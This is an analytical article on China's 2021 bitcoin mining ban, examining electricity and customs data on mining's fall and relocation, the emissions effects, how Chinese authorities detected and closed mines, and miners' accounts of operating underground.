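Mining probably does not account for all of the estimated 3.9 GW fall in Inner Mongolia. Averaged over the seasons, all the provinces outside Sichuan and Yunnan together held a little over half of China's hash rate, which comes to only about 3.4 GW if the country's mines drew 6.4 GW in total. Inner Mongolia's energy-saving programme also covered factories, and any that cut back under it would add to the apparent effect of the ban.

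George and colleagues test whether energy curbs affect their estimate. Since 2016 China has set its provinces targets for total energy use and for energy per unit of output, and in June 2021 the NDRC gave nine of them its most serious warning for missing their targets. Allowing for these warnings raises the estimated fall slightly, from 1,170 to 1,247 GWh. But the nine included Xinjiang and Yunnan and not Inner Mongolia, where about three-fifths of the total fall occurred, so the test does not account for any curbs there.

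With controls for the energy warnings, Covid-19 lockdowns and each province's brightness at night (a rough measure of economic activity), the estimate is 1,190 GWh, almost the same as without them. Starting the ban at a different date in each province gives 1,245 GWh, but the margin of error is so wide that the result is no longer distinguishable from zero, even at the 10% significance level.

The regression does not control separately for the power shortages of autumn 2021, when much of China rationed electricity. It removes only the part of the shortage that hit every province equally. Extra rationing in the mining provinces would make the ban's effect look larger than it was, while extra rationing in coastal factory towns would make it look smaller. The regression also projects each province's growth before the ban forward to July 2023, so a province whose growth slowed after May 2021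 for any reason looks as though it had lost mines.

The ban may also have affected the comparison provinces. After it, the mining provinces sent 14% more electricity to the rest of China, about 1,679 GWh a month each, though the new dams account for some of this. If the extra supply let factories elsewhere run longer, consumption there would have risen, widening the gap between the two groups even if no more mines closed.

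#### Sichuan

Recorded electricity consumption did not fall in Sichuan, but this may not mean that its miners carried on. George and colleagues suggest that the province's many small dams may have supplied miners with power outside the grid, where regulators could not see it, and that the provincial government was slow to act. Neither explanation fits the statistics well. If a mine had switched from the grid to a private dam, recorded consumption would have fallen. A mine that had always used a private dam would never have appeared in grid records, so closing it would not have changed them. The government's delay lasted only four weeks, and the data cover more than two years after that.

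The study's other results for Sichuan suggest that consumption fell. Generation there rose by 1,540 GWh a month and exports to other provinces rose by 3,370 GWh. Unless Sichuan also imported more, its monthly consumption must have fallen by about 1,830 GWh rather than risen by 354 GWh. Differences in how statisticians credit the output of the new dams might explain some of the conflict. Until someone resolves it, the 354 GWh figure is too unreliable to show that mining continued there.

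Other customers may also have taken up the power that the mines stopped using. *When Cryptomining Comes to Town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) studies Chinese cities with fixed electricity prices and finds that the arrival of miners led to rationing, and that local wages and investment suffered. If closing the mines ended such rationing, total consumption would fall by less than the mines had been using. Inner Mongolia's energy-saving programme would have the opposite effect, making the fall larger than the mines' own use.

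#### The missing rebound

According to pool data, Chinese mining was back to more than half of its earlier level by January 2022. If the returning miners had used ordinary grid power in the same four provinces, the average fall in electricity use over the 27 months should have been well below the industry's whole earlier load. Instead, the estimated fall is about equal to the middle estimate of that load. Either it includes cuts unrelated to bitcoin, or the returning miners used power that the statistics missed, or they settled in other provinces. GPU mining of Ethereum and other currencies, which the ban also covered, may explain a little of the difference.

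A single average for 27 months cannot show whether consumption dropped steeply in the summer of 2021 and partly recovered by 2023, or fell by less and stayed down, since the average would be much the same in both cases. The study also estimates effects month by month, but only for the first year, and groups all later months together.

The electricity evidence therefore makes it hard to believe that Chinese miners simply hid their addresses in the summer of 2021 and kept their machines running. It is almost no help in studying mining's later return to China.

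### More guesses from less power

According to the estimate in Philpot's series, underground mines in China were producing 145 EH/s by October 2025, nearly twice the roughly 75 EH/s of early 2021. They were probably using less electricity than mines in China did in early 2021.

Engineers rate a rig by the energy it needs for a trillion guesses, in joules per terahash. The load follows by multiplication:

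load in watts = terahashes per second × joules per terahash.

One exahash is a million terahashes, so machines rated at 20 joules per terahash use 20 megawatts for each EH/s, and 145 EH/s would need 2.9 GW. The 20-joule rating is an assumption that suits a fleet of mostly recent machines, and the true figure for China is unknown. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) puts the network's consumption at 16.91 GW in October 2024, when its hash rate was roughly 650 EH/s. That works out at a world average of 26 joules per terahash.

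China's underground fleet may be older than that average. Philpot reported that about 400,000 rigs went offline in Xinjiang in December 2025, while China's estimated hash rate fell by 20 EH/s. If those rigs account for the whole fall, each made about 50 trillion guesses a second on average, half the rate of a good rig in 2021. The last row of the table covers the possibility that most of the fleet is old machines.

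| | Hash rate (EH/s) | Joules per terahash | Load (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 75 | 85 | 6.4 |
| October 2025, recent machines | 145 | 20 | 2.9 |
| October 2025, world average of 2024 | 145 | 26 | 3.8 |
| October 2025, old machines | 145 | 40 | 5.8 |

The 85 joules per terahash in the first row is 6.4 GW divided by 75 EH/s, so it shares the uncertainty of the underlying Cambridge estimate. On these numbers, the underground industry uses less power than the legal one did unless its rigs need more than 44 joules per terahash. With the IMF's lower figure for 2021, the two industries would use about the same amount of power.

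With more efficient chips, hash rate can rise while electricity use falls. If efficiency improved from 85 to 26 joules per terahash, a miner could double the hash rate and still use about 40% less electricity. An official who tracked only hash rate would conclude that the ban had failed and the industry had grown, even though electricity meters would show an industry perhaps half its former size. The industry would also be easier to hide, because a mine with modern rigs needs a smaller power connection for the same income.

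A load of 3 or 4 GW would also be undetectable in the kind of data that George and colleagues used, because their estimate for the four provinces has a standard error of 3.7 GW. Outsiders with only published provincial statistics could barely detect the disappearance of the whole Chinese mining industry, let alone the return of half of it. Power companies can do far better because they meter each customer.

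### Where the machines went

Customs records list goods by product code and destination, so they can help trace the rigs that left China. George and colleagues identified the Chinese export codes for complete mining machines and for hashboards, the circuit boards that carry the mining chips. They compared these exports with those of similar computer products, such as keyboards and scanners, and compared the six countries with the most mining outside China (the United States, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Canada, Russia and Iran) with the rest of the world. After the ban, exports of mining equipment to the six countries rose by 30% relative to the two comparisons combined.

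The United States, which the study names as the main destination, was the largest single one, but the other five countries together took more of the extra equipment. Exports to the United States rose by $33.8 million a month for the average product code, or 15% of their earlier level. Exports to the other five rose by $11.1 million each, or 89% of the earlier level, for a combined $55.5 million. The estimate for the five is shaky. With a different statistical procedure, it shrinks to $7.9 million each and is no longer distinguishable from zero, though the combined total of $39.5 million would still be slightly higher than the American one.

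American customs data show a larger jump. Imports from all countries under the code for mining machines rose by 58% relative to similar goods, or $209 million a month. Direct shipments from China nearly doubled but accounted for only $39 million of that increase. Some of the rest may be Chinese equipment shipped through third countries. China made most of the world's mining machines but supplied only about an eighth of the imports under this code before the ban, so the code also seems to cover many other goods.

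Within the United States, the equipment went mainly where miners already were. The five states that the study counts as mining hubs (Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California) increased their imports of it by 32% relative to other states and other goods. American imports peaked several months after the ban, and George and colleagues infer that the rise came from American miners buying to expand rather than simply from Chinese owners selling idle machines. Expansion made economic sense because the shutdown had greatly raised earnings elsewhere. "Relocation" is therefore an imprecise term, since only part of the shift in mining involved moving machines out of China.

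#### How much electricity use moved with them

Electricity use rose by 416 GWh a month in each of the five American mining states, relative to other states. Businesses accounted for the whole increase and household use did not rise, as one would expect if the new customers were industrial mines. The total for the five states is 2,078 GWh a month, an average load of 2.8 GW. A cruder comparison between countries, which does not adjust for weather, puts the increase for the United States at 8,034 GWh, which George and colleagues themselves consider rather large.

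A single regression covering Chinese provinces and American states gives an estimate of the net effect. Electricity consumption fell by an estimated 1,692 GWh in each Chinese mining province and rose by 419 GWh in each American mining state. At those rates, growth in five American states would have offset 31% of the fall in China's four mining provinces. The equivalent figure for fossil-fuel generation is 37%.

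The fall of 1,692 GWh sits oddly beside the 1,170 GWh of the main estimate, and the difference seems to come from a misreading of the regression. Their equation contains one term for mining places in both countries, which comes out at +419 GWh, and another for whatever is different about the Chinese ones, which comes out at −1,692. A Chinese mining province is subject to both terms, so its consumption changed by

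419 − 1,692 = −1,273 GWh,

which is close to the main estimate. The same addition brings the fall in fossil-fuel generation from 1,421 GWh to 995, against 953 in the study's analysis of China alone. On the corrected figures, American growth undid about 41% of the fall in electricity use and 54% of the fall in fossil-fuel generation.

The American increase may be overstated, however, because more than a third of it comes from California, where George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines. Treating California as an ordinary state reduces the increase to 1,252 GWh, or 27% of the Chinese fall. Some of the growth that the study attributes to the ban would probably have happened anyway, because the price of bitcoin reached a record in November 2021 and a high price encourages mining in Texas.

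But the calculation covers only China and the United States. The study had no monthly consumption figures for Kazakhstan, Russia or Iran, and Kazakhstan took in a great many Chinese machines. For *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, Estecahandy (2023) interviewed people in the industry there. The sales manager of a company that had just built a 180-megawatt mine recalled dozens of calls a day from Chinese owners looking for somewhere to run their machines. A dealer in Astana obtained "a huge amount" of machines and quickly found buyers for them. Kazakhstan's electricity use rose by 8% in 2021, after years of growing by 1% or 2%, and the grid operator recorded demand 1,500 megawatts higher in the first ten months than a year before.

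Mining did not cause all of that rise, and it was already growing in Kazakhstan before May 2021. If mining caused most of the rise, Kazakhstan alone took over about a fifth of the load that China had shed, at least until the Kazakh government began closing mines in early 2022. George and colleagues estimate that other countries undid about a third of the ban's effect. For the first year, that estimate is therefore more likely too low than too high, and half is plausible.

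### Whether the move raised bitcoin's emissions

Beijing gave carbon emissions as one of its reasons for the ban, and several researchers have asked whether driving miners abroad made bitcoin more carbon-intensive. In *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (2022), de Vries, Gallersdörfer, Klaaßen and Stoll estimated that the renewable share of the network's electricity fell from 41.6% in 2020 to 25.1% in August 2021. De Vries told The Independent that American natural gas had mainly replaced Chinese hydropower, and that coal from Kazakhstan was much dirtier than Chinese coal. Together these changes raised the carbon emitted per unit of electricity by about 17%.

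To calculate the drop in the renewable share, the researchers took miners' locations from Cambridge's pool data and assigned each miner the average power mix of its country (Fortune, 2022). They used data for August 2021, when the Cambridge map's figure of zero for China was almost certainly wrong. If many Chinese miners were still running on hydropower behind foreign IP addresses, the true drop was smaller.

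A region's average power mix is also an unreliable guide to how closing a mine affects fossil-fuel generation. When a mine that uses hydropower shuts, the dam's output goes to other users and a coal plant can burn less. George and colleagues found that fossil-fuel generation fell in Yunnan after the ban, although more than 80% of the province's electricity is renewable. In the American mining states, the extra power came largely from old coal plants, which ran 1.8 hours longer a day.

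Ibañez and colleagues, who work for blockchain research organisations, used the average-mix approach to simulate new bans under 2024 conditions. They assumed that the mining would move to the remaining countries in proportion to their existing shares. In their model, a ban in all of China lowers emissions by 2.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A ban only in coal-fired Xinjiang lowers them by 3.1 million tonnes, while a ban only in Sichuan raises them by 1.7 million. They also cite an earlier forecast by Sang and colleagues for a Chinese ban, which ranged from a fall of 0.2% to a rise of 4.4% depending on where the miners were assumed to go.

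George and colleagues measured power generation, which is better evidence than a simulation, and found a net reduction. On the corrected figures, fossil-fuel generation in China and the United States together fell by about 1,850 GWh a month. Kazakhstan generates 87% of its electricity from fossil fuels, according to Mellor, so a 1.5 GW load there would have offset about half of that reduction for as long as it lasted.

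## How Chinese authorities found and closed mines

Officials closing the mines had better records than the published provincial totals. State-owned companies deliver most of China's electricity and carry most of its internet traffic. Large mines show up in electricity records, while small ones may show up only in internet traffic. Officials also relied on tips and inspections, and a lawsuit seems to have revealed one very large mine.

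### Cutting off the large mines

Officials in Sichuan began by asking the power companies which of their customers were miners. The National Energy Administration, the central regulator, required the province's energy regulator to hold a meeting about mining on 2 June 2021. Some mines there were still operating as usual, according to CoinDesk's *Sichuan Energy Regulator to Meet to Discuss Bitcoin Mining* (2021). The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply* described a meeting early that month where the provincial energy bureau wanted to know how many mines the state-owned power companies supplied and what closing them would cost the hydropower business.

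The 26 projects that Sichuan listed for closure on 18 June were easy to find because they had tried to work with the government, registering and setting up in designated industrial zones. Most had started between 2018 and 2021, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021). One, in Heishui county, held 80,000 machines and ran on electricity from a state-owned hydropower plant. Its owner had more than ten mines in the province and was a frequent guest at government events, where officials praised him as a model energy consumer, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2021). The mine stopped at nine in the evening on 19 June, one day after the order.

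A power company can disconnect a mine without entering the building or knowing who owns the machines. Sichuan sent its order to companies including the Sichuan Energy Investment Group and State Grid, according to the translation in CoinDesk's *Sichuan Becomes Latest Chinese Province to Order Bitcoin Miner Shutdown*. Officials in Xinjiang likewise ordered power plants in the Zhundong zone to close the mines there. After that order, miners with a combined load of 1.9 gigawatts (GW) in Xinjiang reportedly shut down, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021). That is about 30% of the 6.4 GW that all of China's mines probably used. It is also three times the fall that George and colleagues estimated for Xinjiang from electricity statistics, which is another reason not to rely on their figures for single provinces.

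Electricity records are less useful when a mine has its own supply. Some Sichuan miners bought power directly from small hydropower plants, bypassing State Grid, and The Block expected the order to be less effective against them. Miners can also hide their consumption within a larger customer's. By October 2021 small miners were making deals with existing factories, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown* (2021), while government agencies and state companies searched for abnormal consumption. Such screening depends on accurate records of who the customers are, because a constant heavy load is suspicious in a warehouse but ordinary in an aluminium smelter.

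### Tracing internet addresses

Small mines escape this kind of screening, but they still have to communicate with a mining pool over the internet. The authorities can look for that traffic, identify the IP address it comes from, and find the electricity account at the same premises. Zhou, Dong and colleagues, some of them at China's state telecoms research institute, studied how to detect such traffic in *Research on the behavior monitoring of virtual currency mining Trojan* (2022). Their methods include recognising the standard format of messages between miner and pool, and checking addresses against lists of known threats.

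Jiangsu and Zhejiang, two rich coastal provinces, published what they found. The Jiangsu Communications Administration announced in early October 2021 that it had identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, mostly in cities such as Suzhou, Xuzhou and Nanjing. Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining* reported that the miners used an average of 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day and had a total hash rate of just over 10 petahashes per second (0.01 EH/s). Zhejiang had identified 4,699 addresses in July, according to Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts dozens of state-owned entities for mining crypto*, which summarised an article from the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's discipline body.

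These operations are small. The Jiangsu figure amounts to a steady load of 10.8 megawatts, which Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) put at 0.01% of the province's electricity demand. The average address used 2.4 kilowatts, less than one powerful rig needs. Even at one kilowatt per machine, the Heishui mine would have used seven times as much electricity as all the mining found in Jiangsu. No power company would notice an extra 2.4 kilowatts in an office block, so address tracing can find miners that electricity monitoring would miss.

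The Jiangsu figures also suggest that bitcoin accounted for little of the mining the province had found. At the 85 joules per terahash estimated for Chinese mining in early 2021, a hash rate of 10 petahashes per second takes only about 0.85 megawatts, less than a tenth of the reported load. The rest probably went to graphics cards and ordinary computers mining other currencies, unless one of the figures is wrong. The addresses in Jiangsu produced about one three-thousandth of the 30 exahashes per second that Cambridge recorded in China that September, so most underground bitcoin mining was in other provinces or went undetected.

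Zhejiang counted the addresses in July 2021, when the Cambridge map showed no mining in mainland China. The count does not disprove the estimate that bitcoin mining had nearly stopped at the start of that month, because many of the addresses may have belonged to infected computers or to people mining other currencies. Some may have been relays for miners elsewhere, a problem Cambridge had encountered in Zhejiang before the ban.

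Counting IP addresses is a poor way to measure the size of the mining industry. One address can represent a single infected laptop or a hall of rigs behind one router, and inspectors may count the same machine twice if its internet provider gives it a new address. The counts also don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many miners the search missed. The security company Qihoo 360 reported an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day across China in November 2021, about twelve times the two provincial totals combined, but its figure has the same weaknesses.

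The pools soon made address tracing harder. In October 2021 AntPool, the second-largest bitcoin pool, stopped accepting connections from mainland addresses, and BTC.com announced that it would close its mainland service. Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations* reports that Bitmain also stopped delivering machines to mainland customers. These withdrawals made mining harder, but they also gave miners who continued a strong reason to connect through a foreign relay. If the relay encrypts the traffic, inspectors in China have much less to identify it by.

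### Inspecting state bodies and universities

Public institutions held 21% of the addresses in Jiangsu, or about 945, and 4% of those in Zhejiang, or 183. The provinces may have defined the state sector differently, so the gap does not show that Jiangsu's officials were more likely to mine.

In September, Zhejiang followed up by sending four joint inspection teams to raid 20 randomly chosen state entities, which had 36 suspect addresses between them. The teams found that 14 of the entities were mining deliberately. Forkast reported that, of all the state entities investigated, 34 had mined deliberately and another 32 had computers that criminals had infected with mining software. Officials took 68 machines out of service and penalised 48 people, including 21 who worked for state entities or Party agencies. An earlier statement by the province gave slightly different totals and said that inspections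 had confirmed mining at 119 addresses in 20 public entities. Those figures may come from another stage of the campaign.

The raids provide a partial test of the address search. In 70% of the entities visited, the address led to deliberate mining. But almost half of the entities for which Zhejiang established a cause were victims of malware, so a detected address is weak evidence against the computer's owner. The raids also can't show how much mining the search missed, because the teams visited only premises it had already flagged.

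Universities received similar instructions. In November 2021 Renmin University told staff, in a guide to finding and removing mining programs, to look for a processor running above 90% and records of many outgoing connections. The university treated these as probable signs of infection and recommended antivirus software and stronger passwords. This check finds a hijacked office computer, but finding a purpose-built rig requires looking inside the server room, because the rig doesn't use the office computers' processors.

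At a video conference on 10 November, the NDRC told provinces to strictly investigate mining in the server rooms of state bodies, according to a guide for Guangdong's universities. Six days later its spokeswoman, Meng Wei, said that the commission would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and on state entities, as Ouyang reported in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (2021). The evidence from Zhejiang suggests that state entities accounted for very little mining, since the 68 machines there would have taken up only a small part of the Heishui warehouse. But state entities were attractive targets because higher power prices do not deter an employee who plugs a rig in at work and pays nothing for the electricity, and because the state can enter its own buildings and discipline its own staff without going to court.

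### Data centres and internet cafes

Mines and data centres look alike from outside, so the national notice of September 2021 called for checks on big-data parks and high-tech zones. Shanghai made data centre operators responsible for their tenants. In the pledge attached to the city's 2022 notice, operators promised to use technical measures to prevent customers from mining, to accept routine inspections, and to let the city post their record on a public website.

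Gansu, in the north-west, issued a similar warning about a year after the national notice. The province was building a hub for a national project to move data processing from the crowded east to the west, where electricity is cheap. The city of Qingyang planned more than 300,000 server racks by 2025, according to Forkast's *Gansu Province warns no crypto mining within national data centers*. CoinGeek reported that Gansu banned mining in the hub and ordered companies setting up data centres to monitor electricity and water consumption and how heavily equipment was used. An operator can use these records to spot a tenant whose machines run at full capacity all day. The records are less useful if the tenant has a lawful reason to run machines that way, and useless if the operator is mining and keeps the records himself.

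In draft measures of May 2021, Inner Mongolia proposed revoking the telecommunications licences of telecoms and internet companies that mined, according to Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021). Feng (2021), in *China bitcoin*, noted that the draft also covered industrial parks, data centres and internet cafes. Internet cafes have gaming computers with graphics cards that can mine when no customer is using them. The authorities could suspend the business of any cafe that mined, according to a translation quoted by Jha in *Inner Mongolia Becomes First Chinese Province to Issue Enforcement Against Bitcoin Mining*. Such penalties are a serious threat to a business that earns its living from other customers, but not to a miner working from a rented shed without a licence.

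### Tips and punitive prices

Inner Mongolia's economic planning agency also published telephone numbers and email addresses for people to report mining. The agency was targeting, among others, mines posing as data centres and landlords who housed miners, according to the South China Morning Post. Tips can reveal things that meters and network records don't show, such as the noise of hundreds of fans or a falling-out between partners. They work best where a mine has neighbours or unhappy employees, because few residents have a reason to report a mine in a remote valley when it pays their rent and wages.

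Provinces also charged mines more for electricity, but they had to identify a mine before they could do so. Hainan followed Inner Mongolia and Sichuan by announcing a plan for higher prices in December 2021, and Shanxi added 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour from 10 May 2022. The NDRC also considered punitive prices for people who mined on household tariffs. A surcharge can make a mine unprofitable even where local officials are reluctant to cut off its power, but it misses the same mines that screening does, which are those with a private electricity supply and those billed as something else.

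### The mine in Fuzhou

One mine in Fuzhou, Jiangxi province (not the larger coastal city of the same name), escaped nearly all of these checks for years while using about a tenth of the city's electricity. Xiao Yi had been the city's Communist Party secretary, a post that outranks the mayor, since 2015.

After the bitcoin boom of late 2017, Xiao travelled to Germany with the businessman Lin Qingxing and signed an agreement with Genesis Mining, then one of the largest bitcoin mining companies. According to The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021), Fuzhou would provide land and political support, Lin's company would build and run two phases of "supercomputing" data centres, and Genesis would supply the machines. The planned investment was more than $1.6 billion. The city's announcement did not mention cryptocurrency.

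Lin's company ran about 160,000 machines and used roughly 10% of Fuzhou's electricity from 2017 to 2020, according to Yang's (2023) *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary*. In 2018, the central government had asked local governments to help mining companies leave the business. Xiao instead presented the company as a leader in big data and cloud computing. He had city departments invent statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use, and he arranged more than 2.4 billion yuan in loans, guarantees and other support. Shen (2023) reported in *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* that when officials came to inspect, Xiao told the company to "put up a performance".

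A dispute between the partners probably exposed the mine. In September 2018 Lin's company stopped paying Genesis, which it accused of paying electricity bills late, and began sending the mining income to its own accounts. Genesis sued in Fuzhou the following year for the return of 560,000 graphics processors and 60,580 bitcoin rigs. A machine usually holds six to eight graphics processors, so the claim covers about 130,000 to 154,000 machines, fairly close to the official figure of 160,000. People familiar with the case told The Block that the local government protected Lin at first. Genesis then went through the German embassy, and the case reached the Supreme People's Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million of the processors. The attention from Beijing revealed that the data centres were being used to mine cryptocurrency.

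This account rests partly on unnamed sources, and The Block offers it as a likely explanation. Some people in the industry also speculated that the scandal had prompted the national ban. The only evidence for that theory is that the discipline authorities placed Xiao under investigation in May 2021, the same month as the State Council committee's statement.

The Party expelled Xiao in November 2021, and in January 2023 state television broadcast his confession. On 22 August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. The bribes came to more than 125 million yuan, according to Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). According to ForkLog's *Former Jiangxi official Yi Xiao sentenced to life in prison*, they dated back to 2008, long before there was a mine in Fuzhou. Bribery on that scale could bring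 a very heavy sentence by itself, so the case is weak evidence of what an official risks for sheltering a mine without taking money.

#### Local officials as the weak link

The Fuzhou mine could be detected without advanced technology. The power supplier metered its electricity, and the departments that falsified its figures must have known they were hiding something, but the information did not reach anyone who wanted to act on it. Beijing relies on cities and counties to search for mines, and Xiao, who ran Fuzhou, was the mine's chief supporter. Lin told the documentary makers that he had persuaded Xiao to back the project by presenting it as a political achievement that the city's digital economy needed. The September 2021 notice made supporting a mine somewhat less attractive by counting new mines against a local government's energy-saving record, although officials who falsify electricity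 statistics can also falsify that record.

The mine ran for about four years, three of them after the central government's 2018 request, before investigators acted against Xiao. The Party did not announce its findings against him until November 2021, so his case cannot explain why other provinces closed their mines so quickly that June. It may have frightened officials afterwards. Shen described him as the most senior official to be punished for supporting mining. Yet in early 2022, according to Forkast, the discipline body warned that state employees were still using public resources to mine.

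The way the mine was discovered is also hard to repeat. Genesis had an embassy's support and about half a million processors at stake, and in 2019 it could still expect a Chinese court to hear a dispute between miners. Courts now treat mining contracts as void, so a cheated partner has less to gain by suing and may draw the authorities' attention to himself. Any lawsuits that miners do bring are still a good source of information. After one ruling that a mining contract was void, a Beijing court alerted Sichuan's planning commission to the mines in the case, and the authorities had them demolished.

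### Fast and slow provinces

The four mining provinces all had large mines on record, but they acted at different times. The order follows their sources of electricity.

| Province | Main power source for mines | First major action in 2021 | Timing relative to Beijing's statement of 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | Coal | 35 mining companies closed, January to April | Before |
| Xinjiang | Coal | Zhundong order, 9 June | 19 days after |
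| Yunnan | Hydropower | Threat to cut supply, 12 June | 22 days after |
| Sichuan | Hydropower | Closure order, 18 June | 28 days after |

To meet its energy targets, Inner Mongolia planned in a notice of 9 March to close existing mines by April, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). The 35 closures reported by the South China Morning Post show that the region's campaign was well under way before the central government's announcement. The draft penalties and the hotline in May targeted the remaining mines.

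Sichuan had less reason to hurry, because in July 2019 it had decided to set up zones for energy-intensive industries that would use hydropower otherwise wasted in summer and autumn. Local media reported that a June 2021 meeting between the energy regulator and the power companies ended without a decision to change policy. The news site TechNode, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that miners would have until September to leave. That would have let them use most of the season's cheap electricity.

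The provincial order cut that short by about three months. It also told local governments to be more aware of their "political stance", which suggests the province expected some of them to comply slowly. The city of Ya'an had acted slightly before the province. On 17 June miners there received a notice to switch off for self-inspection, and the Chinese site BlockBeats reported a deadline of 25 June, according to Forkast. The provincial deadline was five days earlier.

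Sichuan's officials therefore delayed more from reluctance than from inability. They knew where the registered mines were throughout those four weeks, and once they decided to act they needed two days. The province later set the highest known surcharge, but its recorded electricity use did not fall. Provinces with little mining to protect, such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu, could readily publicise their searches. Hebei and Gansu announced their own bans that autumn.

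### Enforcement since 2022

After the large mines closed, local authorities turned to smaller hidden sites. Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, seized 2,957 mining machines between October 2021 and mid-March 2022. Yunfu, in the same province, seized 554 on 15 March, and Mudanjiang in the north-east seized more than 60 that month, according to Forkast. Elsewhere, inspectors found rigs disguised as charging points for electric cars.

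The three cities seized about 3,570 machines in total. If each made 100 trillion guesses a second, a high estimate for a mix of models, they produced 0.36 EH/s. Cambridge recorded 39.6 EH/s in China in January 2022, so the seizures removed less than 1% of it. Other cities were surely seizing machines too, but removing all of China's mining capacity would have taken more than a hundred times the three cities' combined seizures. The seizures also don't show whether the owners bought new machines afterwards.

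From the summer of 2022, officials shifted more of the enforcement work to data centre operators through Shanghai's pledges and Gansu's monitoring rules. A July 2023 draft revision of the national industrial catalogue kept mining among the industries to eliminate. At its November 2025 meeting, the central bank restated only the ban on trading.

Inspectors returned to Xinjiang the following month. The head of Nano Labs, a chip company, estimated that 400,000 machines were switched off there, Asianet Newsable reported. If this unofficial figure is even roughly right, the machines had been drawing at least half a gigawatt, far too much for an electricity supplier to overlook.

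## What miners' accounts and the revival in Xinjiang show

Official records cover the mines that inspectors found, so the main evidence about the mines they missed or left alone comes from miners. A few spoke to journalists under false names in 2021 and 2022, and described small, scattered sites that survived by staying inconspicuous. The later revival in Xinjiang is harder to explain that way, because traders reported machines arriving there in large batches.

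### Who left and who stayed

People in the underground industry told CNBC in December 2021 that how miners responded to the ban depended largely on their size. The biggest companies had cash and contacts abroad and left quickly, many shipping their rigs to Kazakhstan or the United States. Some left their old machines in Asian warehouses and ordered new ones for delivery overseas. Pandemic travel rules and shipping delays made it hard for small miners to follow, and they could not sell their rigs for much because so many used ones had come onto the market at once. One expert said medium-sized miners were "100% screwed". They could not sell their machines at a decent price, and they used too much electricity to run at full capacity unnoticed.

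One miner who stayed, whom CNBC called Ben, had about 6,000 rigs. He ran 5,000 of them in Sichuan on hydropower that he bought directly from plants outside the main grid. He spread the rest around the country, wherever friends with industrial power lines had spare electricity. He also concealed his network location.

A miner calling himself Lee operated on a much smaller scale. He told Forkast in 2022 (*Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground*) that he and his partners had sent their company's machines to the United States and Canada. But he kept his own rigs, just over 20 of them, in China and moved them from large mines to five rural locations in less than a month. He said other miners had set up inside factories and paid the owners for power. Lee had both relocated and gone underground, so adding the two groups together would count miners like him twice.

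Many miners stayed because they doubted that Beijing was serious. Earlier campaigns against cryptocurrency had faded, and 2021 was the Communist Party's centenary, when officials were under pressure to look strong. According to CNBC, some small operators switched off, waited a few weeks and started again with more precautions. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* cites an estimate that owners lost about 170 yuan in profit a day for each idle machine. At that rate, Ben would have lost about a million yuan a day with all his rigs off.

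Lee thought that *guanxi*, the trading of favours through personal connections, would decide who could stay. The experience of Ye, a Sichuan miner, suggests that connections had limits. Caixin Global's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) recounts that Ye had mortgaged his flat and borrowed from relatives to get into the business. A well-connected businessman had negotiated a deal with a state-owned hydropower plant to build a mine in Heishui county, but Ye still had to shut down in 2021.

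Ben was luckier. The authorities noticed suspicious activity at one of his sites, and local officials called the power plant to ask about it. The plant's owner, who liked Ben, covered for him. Ben switched off for a few days, hid his traffic better and started again. The monitoring worked, but the inquiry failed because officials relied on the word of the plant's owner, who was selling Ben electricity.

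### How far to trust the interviews

Journalists could interview only miners who were willing to talk, most of whom had not been caught. Outsiders cannot check what they said, although Ben's figures are at least consistent. His two Sichuan sites had 20 megawatts of capacity between them, or 4 kilowatts for each of the 5,000 rigs, which is about right for machines of that period with their cooling.

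Some of the experts also stood to gain if Chinese miners thought it too risky to stay. Kevin Zhang, who told CNBC that many miners would have to send their machines abroad, worked for Foundry, which had helped bring more than $400 million of mining equipment from China to North America. The South China Morning Post's source, "Bob", offered hosting services in Europe and the United States.

The interviews are good evidence that certain practices existed, because people with different interests described the same ones. But the interviews cannot show how common each practice was or what share of mines inspectors missed.

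Later data supported one claim in CNBC's report and contradicted another. Several sources said that as much as 20% of the world's bitcoin mining was still in China, when the Cambridge map showed none. Five months later, Cambridge published a figure of 21% to 22%. Zhang expected China's share to drop to 5% once the dams ran low in winter, because miners could no longer truck their rigs to Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia as they used to. Instead, China's recorded hash rate rose by almost a third between September and January. Either miners found other power for the winter, or small dams had never supplied as much of the industry as the interviews suggest.

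Very small sites cannot have accounted for most of China's mining after the ban. The country's 39.6 EH/s in January 2022 would have taken about 400,000 rigs making 100 trillion guesses a second each. It would take 66 miners with as many machines as Ben to run that many, or nearly 20,000 with as many as Lee. Marshall Long, an American miner with friends in the Chinese underground, told CNBC that miners there usually worked in units of 20 megawatts or less. A 20-megawatt site uses as much power as a small town, so its supplier must know about it.

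### The return to Xinjiang

In December 2021, CNBC's sources regarded Xinjiang as closed to miners. By 2025, rig traders were telling Miner Weekly that brokers and distributors were shipping notable batches of machines to mines there. The newsletter could not confirm this, because Xinjiang is so large and miners there work in secret. It also could not confirm rumours from anonymous X accounts that authorities had raided several farms in Xinjiang and seized hundreds of thousands of machines. According to a post reproduced by ForkLog (2025), Reuters reported in November 2025 that miners in Xinjiang were starting up again.

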